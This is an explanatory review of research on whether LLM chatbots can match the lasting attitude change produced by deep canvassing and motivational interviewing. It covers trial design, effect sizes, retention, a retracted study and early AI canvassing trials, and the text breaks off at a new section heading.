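# Can conversational AI reproduce the lasting attitude change that follows nonjudgmental listening?

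## Two methods built on nonjudgmental listening, and how lasting change is measured

Deep canvassing and motivational interviewing (MI) are conversation methods that depend on nonjudgmental listening. The practitioner invites the other person's views and shows that he or she understands them, without approving or condemning them. Political organisers use deep canvassing to change attitudes, meaning people's evaluations of a group, a policy or a behaviour. Counsellors use MI to help clients change a behaviour, such as smoking or heavy drinking. In some trials the effects have lasted for months, which is unusual for attempts to persuade.

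Researchers now ask whether a chatbot can get the same results. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to text. Much of the interest comes from cost. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, call in-person deep canvassing the gold standard for durable attitude change on polarising topics, but note that going door to door is expensive and cannot feasibly reach many people. A chatbot can hold many conversations at once for little money. If listening is what changes minds, a health service could offer every smoker a patient chatbot counsellor, and a party, a company or a foreign government could use sympathetic chatbots to try to sway millions of voters.

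### A deep canvassing conversation

The method grew out of the Los Angeles LGBT Center, where staff began talking with people who had voted against same-sex marriage in order to understand them. Its best-known researchers, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, argue in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019) that people resist persuasion partly because giving way means admitting a mistake and partly because it makes them feel open to manipulation. Arguments also invite rebuttal. For example, a voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they will still compete for jobs. A story gives voters less to rebut, and they have less need to defend themselves when the listener does not condemn them. Kalla and Broockman call this combination the "non-judgmental exchange of narratives".

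The canvasser contacts a person unannounced, at the door or by phone, and first asks for their view on a policy and the considerations they see on each side. A University of Wisconsin–Madison training handout, *Deep Canvassing* (2024), outlines a short version of the rest of the conversation. The canvasser explains that they aren't there to shame anyone, asks permission to explore the person's reasoning, and asks for a rating from 1 to 10. The canvasser then tells a story about someone the issue affects and asks for a rating again. If the number has changed, the canvasser asks why the new one feels right. If it hasn't, the canvasser asks how the story made the person feel. Fuller versions also ask the voter for a story. In an earlier study in South Florida, canvassers talked about transgender people and then asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different.

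Suppose a canvasser asks a man whether the state should give driving licences to unauthorised immigrants. He rates his support at three, because he thinks people who break the rules shouldn't be rewarded for it. She says she can hear that fairness matters to him and asks where that comes from. Then she tells him about a neighbour, a roofer without papers, who drove his daughter to hospital one night and took the back roads because he was afraid of a traffic stop. She asks whether he has ever been stuck like that. He says he once lost his own licence over unpaid fines, and his brother-in-law drove him to work for four months. "So you were one favour away from losing the job," she says. When she asks him to rate his support again, he says five, explaining that he still doesn't like the idea but people have to get to work.

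She never told him that three was wrong, and the reason he gives for five is his own.

### A motivational interviewing session

Motivational interviewing (MI) starts from ambivalence. Many smokers know that cigarettes harm them but keep smoking because they also enjoy it. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, treats such mixed feelings as normal. In MI, a client's statements in favour of changing are called change talk, and statements in favour of staying the same are called sustain talk. The counsellor tries to draw out more change talk without disputing the sustain talk, because a client who hears someone else argue for change tends to argue against it.

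Counsellors rely mainly on four skills: open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. Open questions call for more than a yes or no. Affirmations name a strength or an effort the client has shown. Reflections restate what the client said or offer a guess at what lies behind it. In SAMHSA's example, a client drinks because he is lonely. He may have lost his wife, or he may find it hard to make friends, so the counsellor states the likelier explanation and waits to see whether he goes on or corrects it. The manual recommends at least two reflections for every question, to keep the session from turning into an interrogation. Summaries combine several of the client's statements and emphasise the change talk. A client therefore hears each reason for changing three times: in his or her own words, in the reflection and in the summary.

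*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM counsellor for smokers. Clinicians on the team found that early versions turned to the subject of smoking too quickly and did too little to build rapport. Planning comes last in motivational interviewing, and the team instructed the chatbot to delay it until the client's sustain talk had subsided, because a premature plan can drive people away from change.

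In an invented example, a counsellor asks a night-shift nurse what smoking does for her. She says it gives her the only ten minutes of the shift when nobody wants anything, but lately the stairs leave her winded when she carries her grandson. The counsellor replies, "You need those ten minutes, and the stairs worry you," ending with the reason for change so that the conversation continues from there. The nurse says her grandson is four and notices when she is out of breath. The counsellor remarks that she came in on her day off to talk about this, sums up what she has said about the breaks, the stairs and the boy, and asks what, if anything, she would like to do next. She thinks she could keep the break and leave the cigarettes in her locker. They agree on which nights she will try it.

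Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, separate motivational interviewing into a relational component, which includes the counsellor's empathy, and a technical component, which consists of the skills themselves. They consider the technical component easy to translate into a chatbot.

### Whose goal the conversation serves

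The main difference between the methods is that MI supports a change the client is already considering, while a canvasser brings the goal to the conversation. The nurse was already thinking about her smoking, but the man at the door was not thinking about driving licences until the canvasser knocked. According to SAMHSA's manual, "It is not a change goal until the client says so." The method's founders, Miller and Rollnick (2023), also deny in their standard textbook, *Motivational Interviewing*, that MI is a way of getting people to do what the practitioner wants.

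The contrast is less clear in practice, because some clients come to treatment under a court order and see no problem with their drinking, and because counsellors do steer. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, asks practitioners to decide consciously whether to favour one outcome. He would stay neutral with someone deciding whether to have children, but would gently push a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine towards change. Neutrality takes effort, since a counsellor who listens a little more keenly to one side can influence the client's decision without knowing it. Miller doubts that a perfectly balanced conversation counts as MI.

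So the safeguard is the practitioner's commitment to the client's interests, and the technique can work without it. Miller and Rollnick acknowledge that practitioners have used some of these skills for their own ends. Black and Forsberg, in *Ethical Challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, go further and argue that the method cannot by itself establish whether a given use of it is permissible. The difference in goals also limits what a trial of one method can prove about the other. A chatbot that raises smokers' confidence about quitting builds on a wish they already have, but there may be no such wish to build on when the subject is whether somebody else should get a driving licence.

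Researchers have proposed three mechanisms for the effects. People who feel understood have less need to defend themselves, so they can consider another view without losing face. People also move towards positions they hear themselves argue for (self-persuasion). And people may warm to a group when they imagine themselves in a member's situation (perspective-taking) or hear about a member's experience (perspective-getting). *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) distinguishes these two strategies. Most real conversations mix all of these mechanisms. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that this was true of the South Florida study, and that its effects could have come simply from basic information about who transgender people are.

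### How a trial shows that a change has lasted

The second rating on the doorstep is weak evidence, because a person may raise it to please the visitor and return to the first rating within days. Trials therefore choose at random who gets the conversation, so that the groups are alike on average at the start. The comparison group usually gets a placebo conversation on an unrelated topic, so that both groups spend time chatting and only the subject differs. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues assigned 1,108 US adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or their taste in smartphones.

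Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. To make that harder, *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) told participants that the study was about how people interact with chatbots on randomly chosen topics. Everyone typed at least ten words in each of five rounds, without pasting. The comparison group discussed technology in everyday life.

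Kalla and Broockman randomly varied whether canvassers exchanged stories without judgment and kept the rest of the conversation the same, which tests the effect of that exchange rather than of the whole visit. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots with a placebo and with a video of a teacher explaining a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy, using surveys immediately afterwards and five weeks later. Because the teacher in the video cannot listen to the viewer, this design compares a chatbot with a human message, not with a human listener.

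Studies use different scales, so researchers convert results into standard deviations (SDs). They take the difference between the two groups' averages and divide it by the usual spread of answers. Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect straight after the conversation. Suppose that two groups both start at an average of 50 on a 100-point scale of warmth towards immigrants, with an SD of 25:

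| | Conversation group | Placebo group | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 55 | 50 | 5 points | 0.20 SD |
| Five weeks later | 54 | 51 | 3 points | 0.12 SD |

Retention is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. The placebo group also gained a point, perhaps because of something in the news, so only three of the four points remaining in the conversation group can be attributed to the conversation. Someone who followed only that group would count all four of the original five points and report 80%.

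Retention is hard to estimate precisely when effects are small, as they are here. One of Kalla and Broockman's experiments found an effect of 0.08 SD, which would be two points on this scale. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the follow-up effect of 0.12 SD is also about 0.12 SD, so the data would fit almost anything from complete disappearance to no fading at all. Larger samples narrow that range, and so does adjusting for people's answers before the conversation. High retention also means little by itself, because the initial effect may have been trivial.

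People who skip the follow-up cause a different problem. If more of them drop out of one group than the other (differential attrition), the people who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable. For example, a group of 500 might still average 50 after a conversation that changed nobody. If the 50 coldest members, who average 10, resented the chat and ignore the second survey, the remaining 450 average 54.4. The group appears to have gained more than four points, which is larger than the three-point effect in the table. Attrition can also hide a real effect if the people whom the conversation moved are the ones who leave. A placebo conversation of similar length and effort helps because it gives both groups about the same reason to quit. Researchers also compare the dropout rates and check whether those who stayed in each group gave similar answers at the start.

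### Three answers

Costello and colleagues prompted an LLM to conduct a deep canvassing conversation. They conclude that it can simulate key elements of the human version and produce measurable attitude change.

According to a rival view, AI changes minds mainly by supplying information. The central evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), whose experiments randomly assigned models to one of eight sets of instructions. One told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. Another, labeled deep canvassing, told it to draw out and listen to the user's views before giving arguments. This is a reduced version of the method Kalla and Broockman describe, because it ends in argument and doesn't require either side to tell a story. Its results should not be treated as a test of their method just because the two share a name.

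The remaining answer is that little of the persuasion researchers measure happens outside paid studies. Participants in those studies talk to the chatbot about immigration because someone recruited them. People who hold this view can accept that an AI changes minds in an experiment, but they doubt that many people would start such a conversation at home, or stay in it long enough for the listening to matter.

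## What human canvassers and counsellors achieve

All three answers depend on how much a human conversation achieves, because they compare AI with one. Most trials of deep canvassing found an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and several still found it months later. Motivational interviewing has an effect of similar size when compared with no help, but does little better than other treatments.

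### The retracted study

The first famous result for this kind of canvassing was unreliable. In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green about canvassers who talked with voters about same-sex marriage. According to Good Authority's *Fake study on changing attitudes*, the reported effect was 0.4 points on a five-point scale straight after one short conversation and 0.8 points nine months later. It would be remarkable for an effect to double without any effort to sustain it, since persuasion usually fades.

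David Broockman and Joshua Kalla discovered the problems when they tried to repeat the work, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). *Science* withdrew the paper less than six months after publication. McNutt (2015) gave the journal's reasons in *Editorial retraction*. LaCour claimed to have paid people to take the surveys, but his attorney confirmed that he had not. His statement about who funded the work was also false. Other researchers had found statistical irregularities in the answers, and LaCour had not produced the original data for anyone to check. Green agreed to the retraction, but LaCour did not.

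The paper is therefore not evidence for or against the method. The canvassers were real, though, and came from the Los Angeles LGBT Center, which was still holding these conversations and wanted to know whether they worked.

### Ten minutes at the door in Miami

In December 2014 Miami-Dade County passed an ordinance protecting transgender people from discrimination in housing, employment and public accommodations. Campaigners feared a backlash, so in June 2015 volunteers and staff from the Los Angeles centre and SAVE, a South Florida LGBT organisation, went door to door. Broockman and Kalla evaluated the conversations in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016).

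The researchers mailed 68,378 registered voters an invitation to an online survey that had no visible link to canvassing, and 1,825 took it. They then randomly assigned these people, by household, to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. Fifty-six canvassers, 15 of them transgender, knocked on doors, and 501 people across the two groups answered. The researchers sent those 501 people follow-up surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. Each survey included a few questions about transgender people among dozens on other subjects, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had connected the surveys with the visit.

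The recycling conversation also solved a problem with any door-to-door trial. Canvassers never reach most of the people on their list, and people who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't. Because the placebo canvassers knocked too, Broockman and Kalla could compare the people who opened the door in each group. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, show how many more survey responses a trial needs without this comparison. If canvassers reach one voter in five and move those voters by five percentage points, the full groups differ by only one point, and a researcher needs about 80,000 responses to detect the difference. If the canvassers could reach everyone, 3,200 would be enough.

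In Miami, people who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on a feeling thermometer, which measures how warmly people feel about a group. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Broockman and Kalla also combined several questions into an index of acceptance. The conversation group scored higher on it than the placebo group at all four follow-ups, including the one at three months, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. Both Democrats and Republicans became more accepting, as did people who had started out less accepting than average. The overall conclusion was the same whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

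The results on the ordinance are weaker. At three days and at three weeks, the two groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", which the canvassers had explained only to the other group. They recorded this suspicion before the six-week survey and added a definition to the question. In that survey, the conversation group was 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. Recording the hypothesis in advance makes this result more credible, but they changed the question after two surveys had found no difference, so the result deserves less confidence than the one on acceptance.

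In the six-week survey, everyone also watched one of three real attack advertisements from campaigns elsewhere, which used hostile stereotypes of transgender people. They then answered the question about the law again. Support fell in both groups, but it was still 0.40 points higher in the conversation group. By three months the effect of the advertisement had worn off, and the gap was 0.30 points.

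That is encouraging, with two reservations. First, Broockman and Kalla used one-tailed tests here, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. Under the stricter two-tailed test, both gaps just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Second, the estimates are imprecise. The fall from 0.36 points at six weeks to 0.30 at three months suggests that 83% of the effect lasted, but each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the true share could be far lower or exceed 100%.

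A single advertisement is also mild opposition. *Gay persuasion update* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, predicts smaller effects in a real campaign, where both sides are trying to persuade the same voters. It still accepts the Miami result as a reason to rethink how hard persuasion is, at least on issues where public opinion is already changing fast. The post also quotes the psychologist Betsy Levy Paluck, who said there was little to compare the trial with because only about 11% of the hundreds of recent studies on reducing prejudice had tested anything in the real world.

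### What happened without the stories

Kalla and Broockman then ran three larger field experiments, which they report in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. In total, 230 canvassers contacted 6,869 voters, according to *How can you change minds on hot-button political issues*, Good Authority's interview with Kalla.

The first experiment took place in central Tennessee, Fresno and Orange County before the 2018 midterm elections, while news channels were covering a "caravan" of migrants heading for the US border. The researchers assigned 2,374 voters to a full conversation about unauthorised immigrants, a shorter version without the exchange of personal stories, or a placebo conversation. Afterwards, 33% of the full-conversation group strongly supported policies that include unauthorised immigrants, compared with 29% of the placebo group. Three to six months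 later, the full-conversation group still expressed less prejudice than the placebo group.

The shorter version had no detectable effect, which is the best evidence that something particular to deep canvassing changes attitudes. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to the exchange of stories without judgment. But removing the stories also makes the conversation shorter, and the voter talks less about his or her own life, so the canvasser has less to listen to. The experiment therefore shows that the combination matters, but not which part of it. Kalla and Broockman later compared different kinds of story, and a 2025 field experiment, which the Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds* summarises, tested listening separately.

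Voters "remembered we were nice, and they remembered what they told us," Dave Fleischer, who founded the Los Angeles centre's canvassing programme, says in The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. His recollection fits the idea of self-persuasion, though it is also what an organiser who believes in asking questions would be likely to notice.

The two other experiments concerned transgender people. In one variation, the canvassers spoke to people by phone, and the effect was slightly smaller than in person. In another, instead of telling a story of their own, the canvassers showed a video of someone describing an experience of prejudice. That worked as well, so the canvasser need not be the person in the story.

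Kalla says that across the three experiments, about five people became more supportive for every 100 conversations. This is a net figure, so more than five may have warmed to the policy while a few others turned against it. Broockman has said that the effects on prejudice were about a third as large as in Miami. He thinks smaller effects are natural when new organisations use the method on a new issue and at a larger scale. If he is right, the later experiments are a better guide than Miami to what canvassers can generally achieve.

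Even the smaller figure is high by the standards of political campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments on ordinary methods such as advertising, phone calls and doorstep visits. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Researchers did sometimes find an effect when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but it then decayed.

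### Later trials, including the failures

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, reanalysed six canvassing trials on a common scale:

| Issue | Where | Effect | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | Florida (the Miami trial) | 0.21 SD | 429 |
| Immigration | California and Tennessee | 0.10 SD | 1,079 |
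| Transgender people | Georgia, Florida, Ohio and Arizona | 0.10 SD | 1,044 |
| Immigration | Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania | 0.11 SD | 1,738 |
| Immigration | California and Tennessee (a later trial) | 0.10 SD | 529 |
| Abortion | Maine | 0.06 SD | 680 |

The Miami trial found an unusually large effect. Weighted by the number of people analysed, the six trials average 0.11 SD, or 0.10 SD without Miami. An effect of 0.10 SD means that the typical person who had the conversation ends up more favourable than about 54% of the placebo group, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect.

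Broockman and colleagues assembled the trials to find out whether canvassers persuade people better when they share the voter's race, sex or age. The trials gave no reliable sign that they do, although many of the academics and campaigners the team surveyed had expected it. For race and for sex, the estimates are precise enough to rule out an advantage of even 0.05 SD. All the canvassers were human, so the result can't show whether a canvasser has to be human to persuade people.

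The result of the trial in Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania can sound large or small depending on the measure. People's Action, the network of grassroots groups that organised the trial among white working-class voters in rural areas and small towns, called it a "game-changer". Its announcement, *As 2020 elections ramp up, new experiment reveals huge potential*, reported that every 100 conversations produced eight new supporters of letting unauthorised immigrants into programmes such as Medicaid, and that the effects lasted at least five months. The organisation chose its most striking question for the announcement. In the common dataset, which puts the trials on one scale, the effect is 0.11 SD, about the same as in the other trials.

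Canvassing has been less successful on abortion. In 2015 volunteers from the Los Angeles centre canvassed neighbourhoods of Los Angeles County that had voted against wider access to abortion. They asked voters to talk about mistakes they had made in their own relationships, and the conversations averaged roughly 10 minutes, as in Miami. Broockman and colleagues surveyed the voters after one week and again after five. They found no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to make a sizeable one unlikely. The 2024 dataset leaves this trial out because nobody had recorded the canvassers' demographics, so its average of 0.11 SD slightly overstates the method's effect.

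The failure in Los Angeles makes the successes more believable, because it suggests that voters in Miami were not simply telling the researchers what a friendly visitor would have wanted to hear. The Los Angeles voters had just as much reason to do that, with the same organisation and nearly the same survey design, and they did not. But the failure also shows that a canvasser can ask for a personal story and listen to it without changing the voter's opinion.

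A later abortion trial changed the method and did somewhat better. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (2022), Kalla, Levine and Broockman worked with 52 canvassers from Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and campaigns for access to them. The canvassers listened for each voter's moral values and then framed their case in those terms. Among 1,034 voters, the conversations greatly increased interest in taking action, but the researchers found only some evidence that policy views changed.

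Broockman and Kalla took part in every trial described so far, so independent tests are especially useful. One comes from Los Angeles County, where a community organisation held more than 1,400 conversations in mostly white neighbourhoods about a proposal to reduce the number of people in jail. Canvassers openly discussed racism against Black people in half of the conversations and left race out of the rest. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes*, found that both versions increased support for the policy after one week. The effects persisted only to a limited extent after voters saw an opposing message, and also at six months.

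Earlier accounts of the same trial differ on how the two versions compared. *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, a conference abstract (Brock-Petroshius, 2024), reported that only the version without race had increased support after a week. Two months later, after a message from the Sheriff's department, that effect had gone and the version that discussed racism was the one that worked. The dissertation behind the project, which has the same title, describes the two versions as comparably effective, with limited effects at two months. The ranking most likely changes between analyses because the difference between the versions is too small for the data to settle. All three accounts support an effect in the first week and an uncertain one after that. This result is less durable than Miami's, on an issue where voters also heard from a trusted opponent.

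### What motivational interviewing achieves

Researchers have tested motivational interviewing far more often than deep canvassing. *Motivational interviewing for substance use reduction* (Schwenker, Dietrich and colleagues, 2023), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. All the trials tested face-to-face sessions with individuals who used alcohol, drugs or both. The number of sessions ranged from one to nine, and each lasted between 10 minutes and almost two and a half hours.

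The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean that MI reduced substance use more than the alternative did. If an interval includes zero, the results are consistent with no difference.

| MI compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 (0.07 to 0.89) | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.25) |
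| Treatment as usual | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.02) | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Assessment and feedback | No trials | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.40) | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.29) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) |

The columns come from different trials, so the drop from 0.48 to 0.12 in the top row cannot be read as 25% retention. The first figure comes from six trials with 471 people, and the medium-term figure comes from 16 trials with 3,137 people. The six trials may have studied people who were easier to help, or they may have overstated the benefit, as small trials often do. The effect of assessment and feedback appears to grow with time, but that comparison is also between different trials.

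The comparison with other active treatments is more useful for judging whether the method is special. The differences range from 0.03 to 0.08 SD, and every interval includes zero. The long-term figure alone draws on 10 trials with 1,908 people. Clients who receive MI therefore do about as well as those who receive another active treatment. Perhaps any structured conversation with an attentive professional helps a little, or perhaps MI works in its own way and happens to produce a benefit of the same size. Trials that compare only final outcomes cannot distinguish these explanations.

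Compared with no intervention, MI made no detectable difference to readiness to change (0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.22), although readiness should rise if change talk works as the theory predicts. Only five trials measured this, and Schwenker and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

They have limited confidence in most of the other figures too. They judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. They rate the certainty of the evidence from very low to moderate, and among the results for substance use, only the medium- and long-term comparisons with assessment and feedback are rated moderate. They expect future studies to change their conclusions. They also ask counsellors to report how closely they followed the method, because reviewers cannot learn much about MI if some of the sessions they count were something else. The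 same problem arises when developers tell a chatbot to practise MI but don't check its transcripts.

Even so, the overall findings have been stable. *Motivational interviewing for substance abuse*, a summary by ISSUP, a society for addiction professionals, describes the 2011 version of the Cochrane review. That version covered 59 studies and had already found that motivational interviewing did better than no treatment and about as well as the alternatives.

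### Who opens the door, and which way they move

The canvassing effects apply to people who come to the door, and most people don't. In Miami, canvassers reached 501 of the 1,825 voters on their list, or 27%, and everyone on that list had already shown some willingness to cooperate by answering a survey. Kalla told Good Authority that almost three-quarters of those who open the door complete the conversation, which takes 11 minutes on average. He considers getting people to the door the hardest part.

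From a list of 100 people, canvassers might reach 27 and finish the conversation with 20. If five in 100 conversations produce a new supporter, those 20 would produce one. Broockman and colleagues use $3 as an example cost for each attempted visit in ordinary canvassing. At that rate, each new supporter would cost around $300. Deep canvassing should cost more because volunteers need training and each conversation takes longer.

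A chatbot could therefore have a larger total effect than volunteers without being more persuasive, if enough people were willing to talk to it. But chatbot trials measure the effect on people who have agreed to chat, so their results should be compared with the volunteers' effect on people who opened the door.

A more serious gap is that these trials tested persuasion in only one political direction. They all took place in the United States, and the canvassers argued for causes that are liberal there: transgender rights, immigrants, access to abortion and fewer people in jail. The method isn't obviously limited to liberal causes. A canvasser could listen without judgment to a supporter of immigration and then tell a story about a family who lost work when wages fell. But the trials often asked voters to extend sympathy to a group they had been judging harshly, and stories may be better suited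 to that than to withdrawing sympathy or settling a dispute about taxes.

In an experiment after the 2016 election, canvassers in Broome County, New York, delivered gentle messages for or against regulating campaign finance. The message against regulation may have backfired and made voters more supportive of regulation, which suggests that even a polite conversation at the door can move people away from the canvasser's position. These were not deep canvassing conversations, so the result doesn't show that deep canvassing fails for conservative causes.

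The MI trials have a different limitation as evidence about attitudes, because they mainly measure how much people drink or which drugs they take. Saying in a survey that you feel warmer towards immigrants takes little effort, whereas cutting down on alcohol takes effort every evening, although many clients already half want to drink less. An effect of 0.12 SD on drinking is therefore the same size as an effect of 0.12 SD on opinions about immigration only in the statistical sense.

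### What a chatbot would have to match

A reasonable standard for attitude change is an effect of about 0.10 SD relative to a placebo conversation, with most of it remaining after three months. The Miami trial's 0.21 SD is too high a standard because five later trials found much smaller effects. The Miami trial followed participants for three months, and some of the immigration results extend to five or six months. A chatbot trial that stops at five weeks may show that an effect is long-lasting compared with the effects of political advertising, but it can't show whether the effect matches the best human results.

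The issue has to be comparable too. A chatbot that shifts opinions on an obscure regulation by 0.30 SD has not outdone the canvassers, who worked on issues where many voters had firm views and a party line to follow. Resistance to opposing messages would be welcome, but it would be unfair to require it, because human canvassers seem to have achieved it in Miami but had much less success in the jail trial.

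Small effects also require large samples. Broockman and colleagues calculate that detecting a shift of five percentage points takes 3,200 responses. That shift is an effect of about 0.10 SD on a question that divides people evenly. Adjusting for earlier answers considerably reduces the number of responses needed. Showing that a chatbot equals a human canvasser is harder than showing that it has some effect. A trial has to detect a difference of 0.05 SD to distinguish a chatbot that is as good as a canvasser from one that is half as good. This takes about four times as many people, and enough of them have to answer the survey three months later.

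For counselling, the standard depends on what the chatbot would replace. If the alternative is no help, it would need to reduce substance use by roughly 0.10 to 0.20 SD and maintain most of that reduction at later follow-ups. If clients could see a counsellor, it would need to do about as well as the counsellor, in a trial large enough to detect whether it did worse. In both cases, researchers would need to record what people drank, smoked or took, since a client can feel readier to change after a session without changing their habits.

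## The view that an AI can carry out deep canvassing

Some researchers think that an AI can already do a deep canvasser's job. *Deep canvassing using AI*, an early draft of the preprint by Costello and colleagues, makes the strongest claim, that "AI can implement deep canvassing" and that this could change minds at scale. In the current draft, they write more cautiously that a model "can simulate key elements" of the method.

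Four trials have tested something close to deep canvassing by AI. In each, the people who talked to the AI ended up more favourable to the position it promoted, at least before the researchers adjusted for the worst-case effect of dropout. It is less clear that deep canvassing caused the difference, because some of the chatbots argued when a canvasser would have kept listening.

### The case for an AI canvasser

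The argument for this view starts from the finding that deep canvassing worked about equally well whoever the canvasser was, and whether they talked in person or by phone. Showing a video of somebody else's experience also worked as well as canvassers telling a story of their own. Most of the effect therefore presumably comes from the procedure. Volunteers learn that procedure from training materials, and a developer can put the same materials into an LLM's instructions.

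A model would then have practical advantages. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* that their chatbot can "engage thousands of individuals simultaneously while maintaining consistent quality", for about 15 cents of computing per conversation. A model also doesn't lose patience, as a volunteer might after hearing the same insult at several doors. That advantage may be smaller than it seems, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found no sign that people got worse at persuasion as they held one text chat after another.

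Offer-Westort and colleagues add that a chatbot with only a fraction of a canvasser's effect could still have a large total effect. Suppose that canvassers win five supporters in every 100 conversations and a chatbot wins one. In 10,000 conversations, the chatbot would win 100 supporters, as many as canvassers would win in 2,000 visits. At Crabtree and colleagues' rate, the computing would cost $1,500, not including the cost of finding 10,000 people willing to chat.

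Campaigners might object that the method was never a script. *Deep Canvass, Deep Change* (2019), a research brief on canvassing about immigration, defines it as "two-way, vulnerable story-sharing" and contrasts it with ordinary electoral canvassing, where canvassers mostly read prepared messages. A chatbot has no past, so it has no such stories of its own to share. Supporters of AI canvassing can point to the video experiment, in which the story belonged to someone who wasn't there, but a human canvasser still chose when to play the video and talked about it afterwards.

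The trials took different approaches to turning the method into software:

| Trial | Issue | How the AI worked | Effect straight after | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Unauthorised immigrants | Asked about the person's experience of immigration and told an immigrant's story | 0.12 SD less prejudice, 0.14 SD more policy support | Imprecise, and no human comparison |
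| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | Mainly college fees for unauthorised immigrants | Drew the person out, then rebutted objections | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | The human comparison was a video |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Transgender rights | Appealed to the person's moral values | 0.09 to 0.13 SD on attitudes | No placebo conversation, and unequal dropout |
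| Offer-Westort and colleagues | Prejudice against transgender people | Chose among pre-written messages | Positive after statistical adjustment | Unequal dropout could account for it |

### Two trials on immigration

Costello and colleagues' study has the strongest design of the four. Its comparison group also talked with an AI, in a conversation with the same structure but about smartphones, so time with a friendly chatbot alone can't explain the result. The researchers also registered their plans in advance.

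The AI's estimated effect was slightly larger than the 0.10 or 0.11 SD found in trials of human canvassers on immigration, but the estimate is imprecise. With about 550 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.12 SD before adjusting for people's earlier answers, so the AI might be twice as effective as a canvasser or might barely work.

The AI's participants also answered their survey straight after the conversation, whereas voters in the Miami trial were first surveyed three days after theirs. An effect that faded overnight would therefore add to the AI's result but not to the canvassers'. Some of the AI's effect on prejudice did last, since Costello and colleagues could still detect it five weeks later, but the immediate figures alone are not enough to show that the two are equally effective.

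Joshua Kalla, who co-led most of the human trials, also worked on *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In December 2024 his team recruited 5,198 people online and tried to persuade them that unauthorised immigrants should pay in-state tuition, the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Some talked to a chatbot, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

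The chatbot ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its instructions drew heavily on materials used to train human canvassers. The instructions told the model to keep each reply under 60 words, let the other person talk, make that person feel safe and reveal something vulnerable about itself. The model had to name the feeling it detected, such as worry or frustration, rather than just say "I understand." It planned each reply in notes that the participant couldn't see, choosing which guidelines to apply.

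Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point index, and the teacher raised it by 0.35 points. The share who favoured the tuition policy rose by about 16 percentage points in both cases. The difference between the chatbot and the teacher could easily be due to chance.

Sixteen points is far more than the five new supporters per 100 conversations that canvassers won at the door. This doesn't show that the chatbot is three times as good, because the video did equally well, and nobody has suggested that a three-minute clip beats a ten-minute visit by that much. The setting probably inflated both results, since participants were taking a survey, had instructions to pay attention, and answered questions about a specific policy moments after hearing the case for it. The tie between the chatbot and the video is therefore the useful result. It is a respectable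 one for the chatbot, because the team chose a video that had been unusually persuasive in earlier research. But the video involved no listening, so the tie doesn't show that the chatbot can match a canvasser.

### Whether people need to think they are talking to a human

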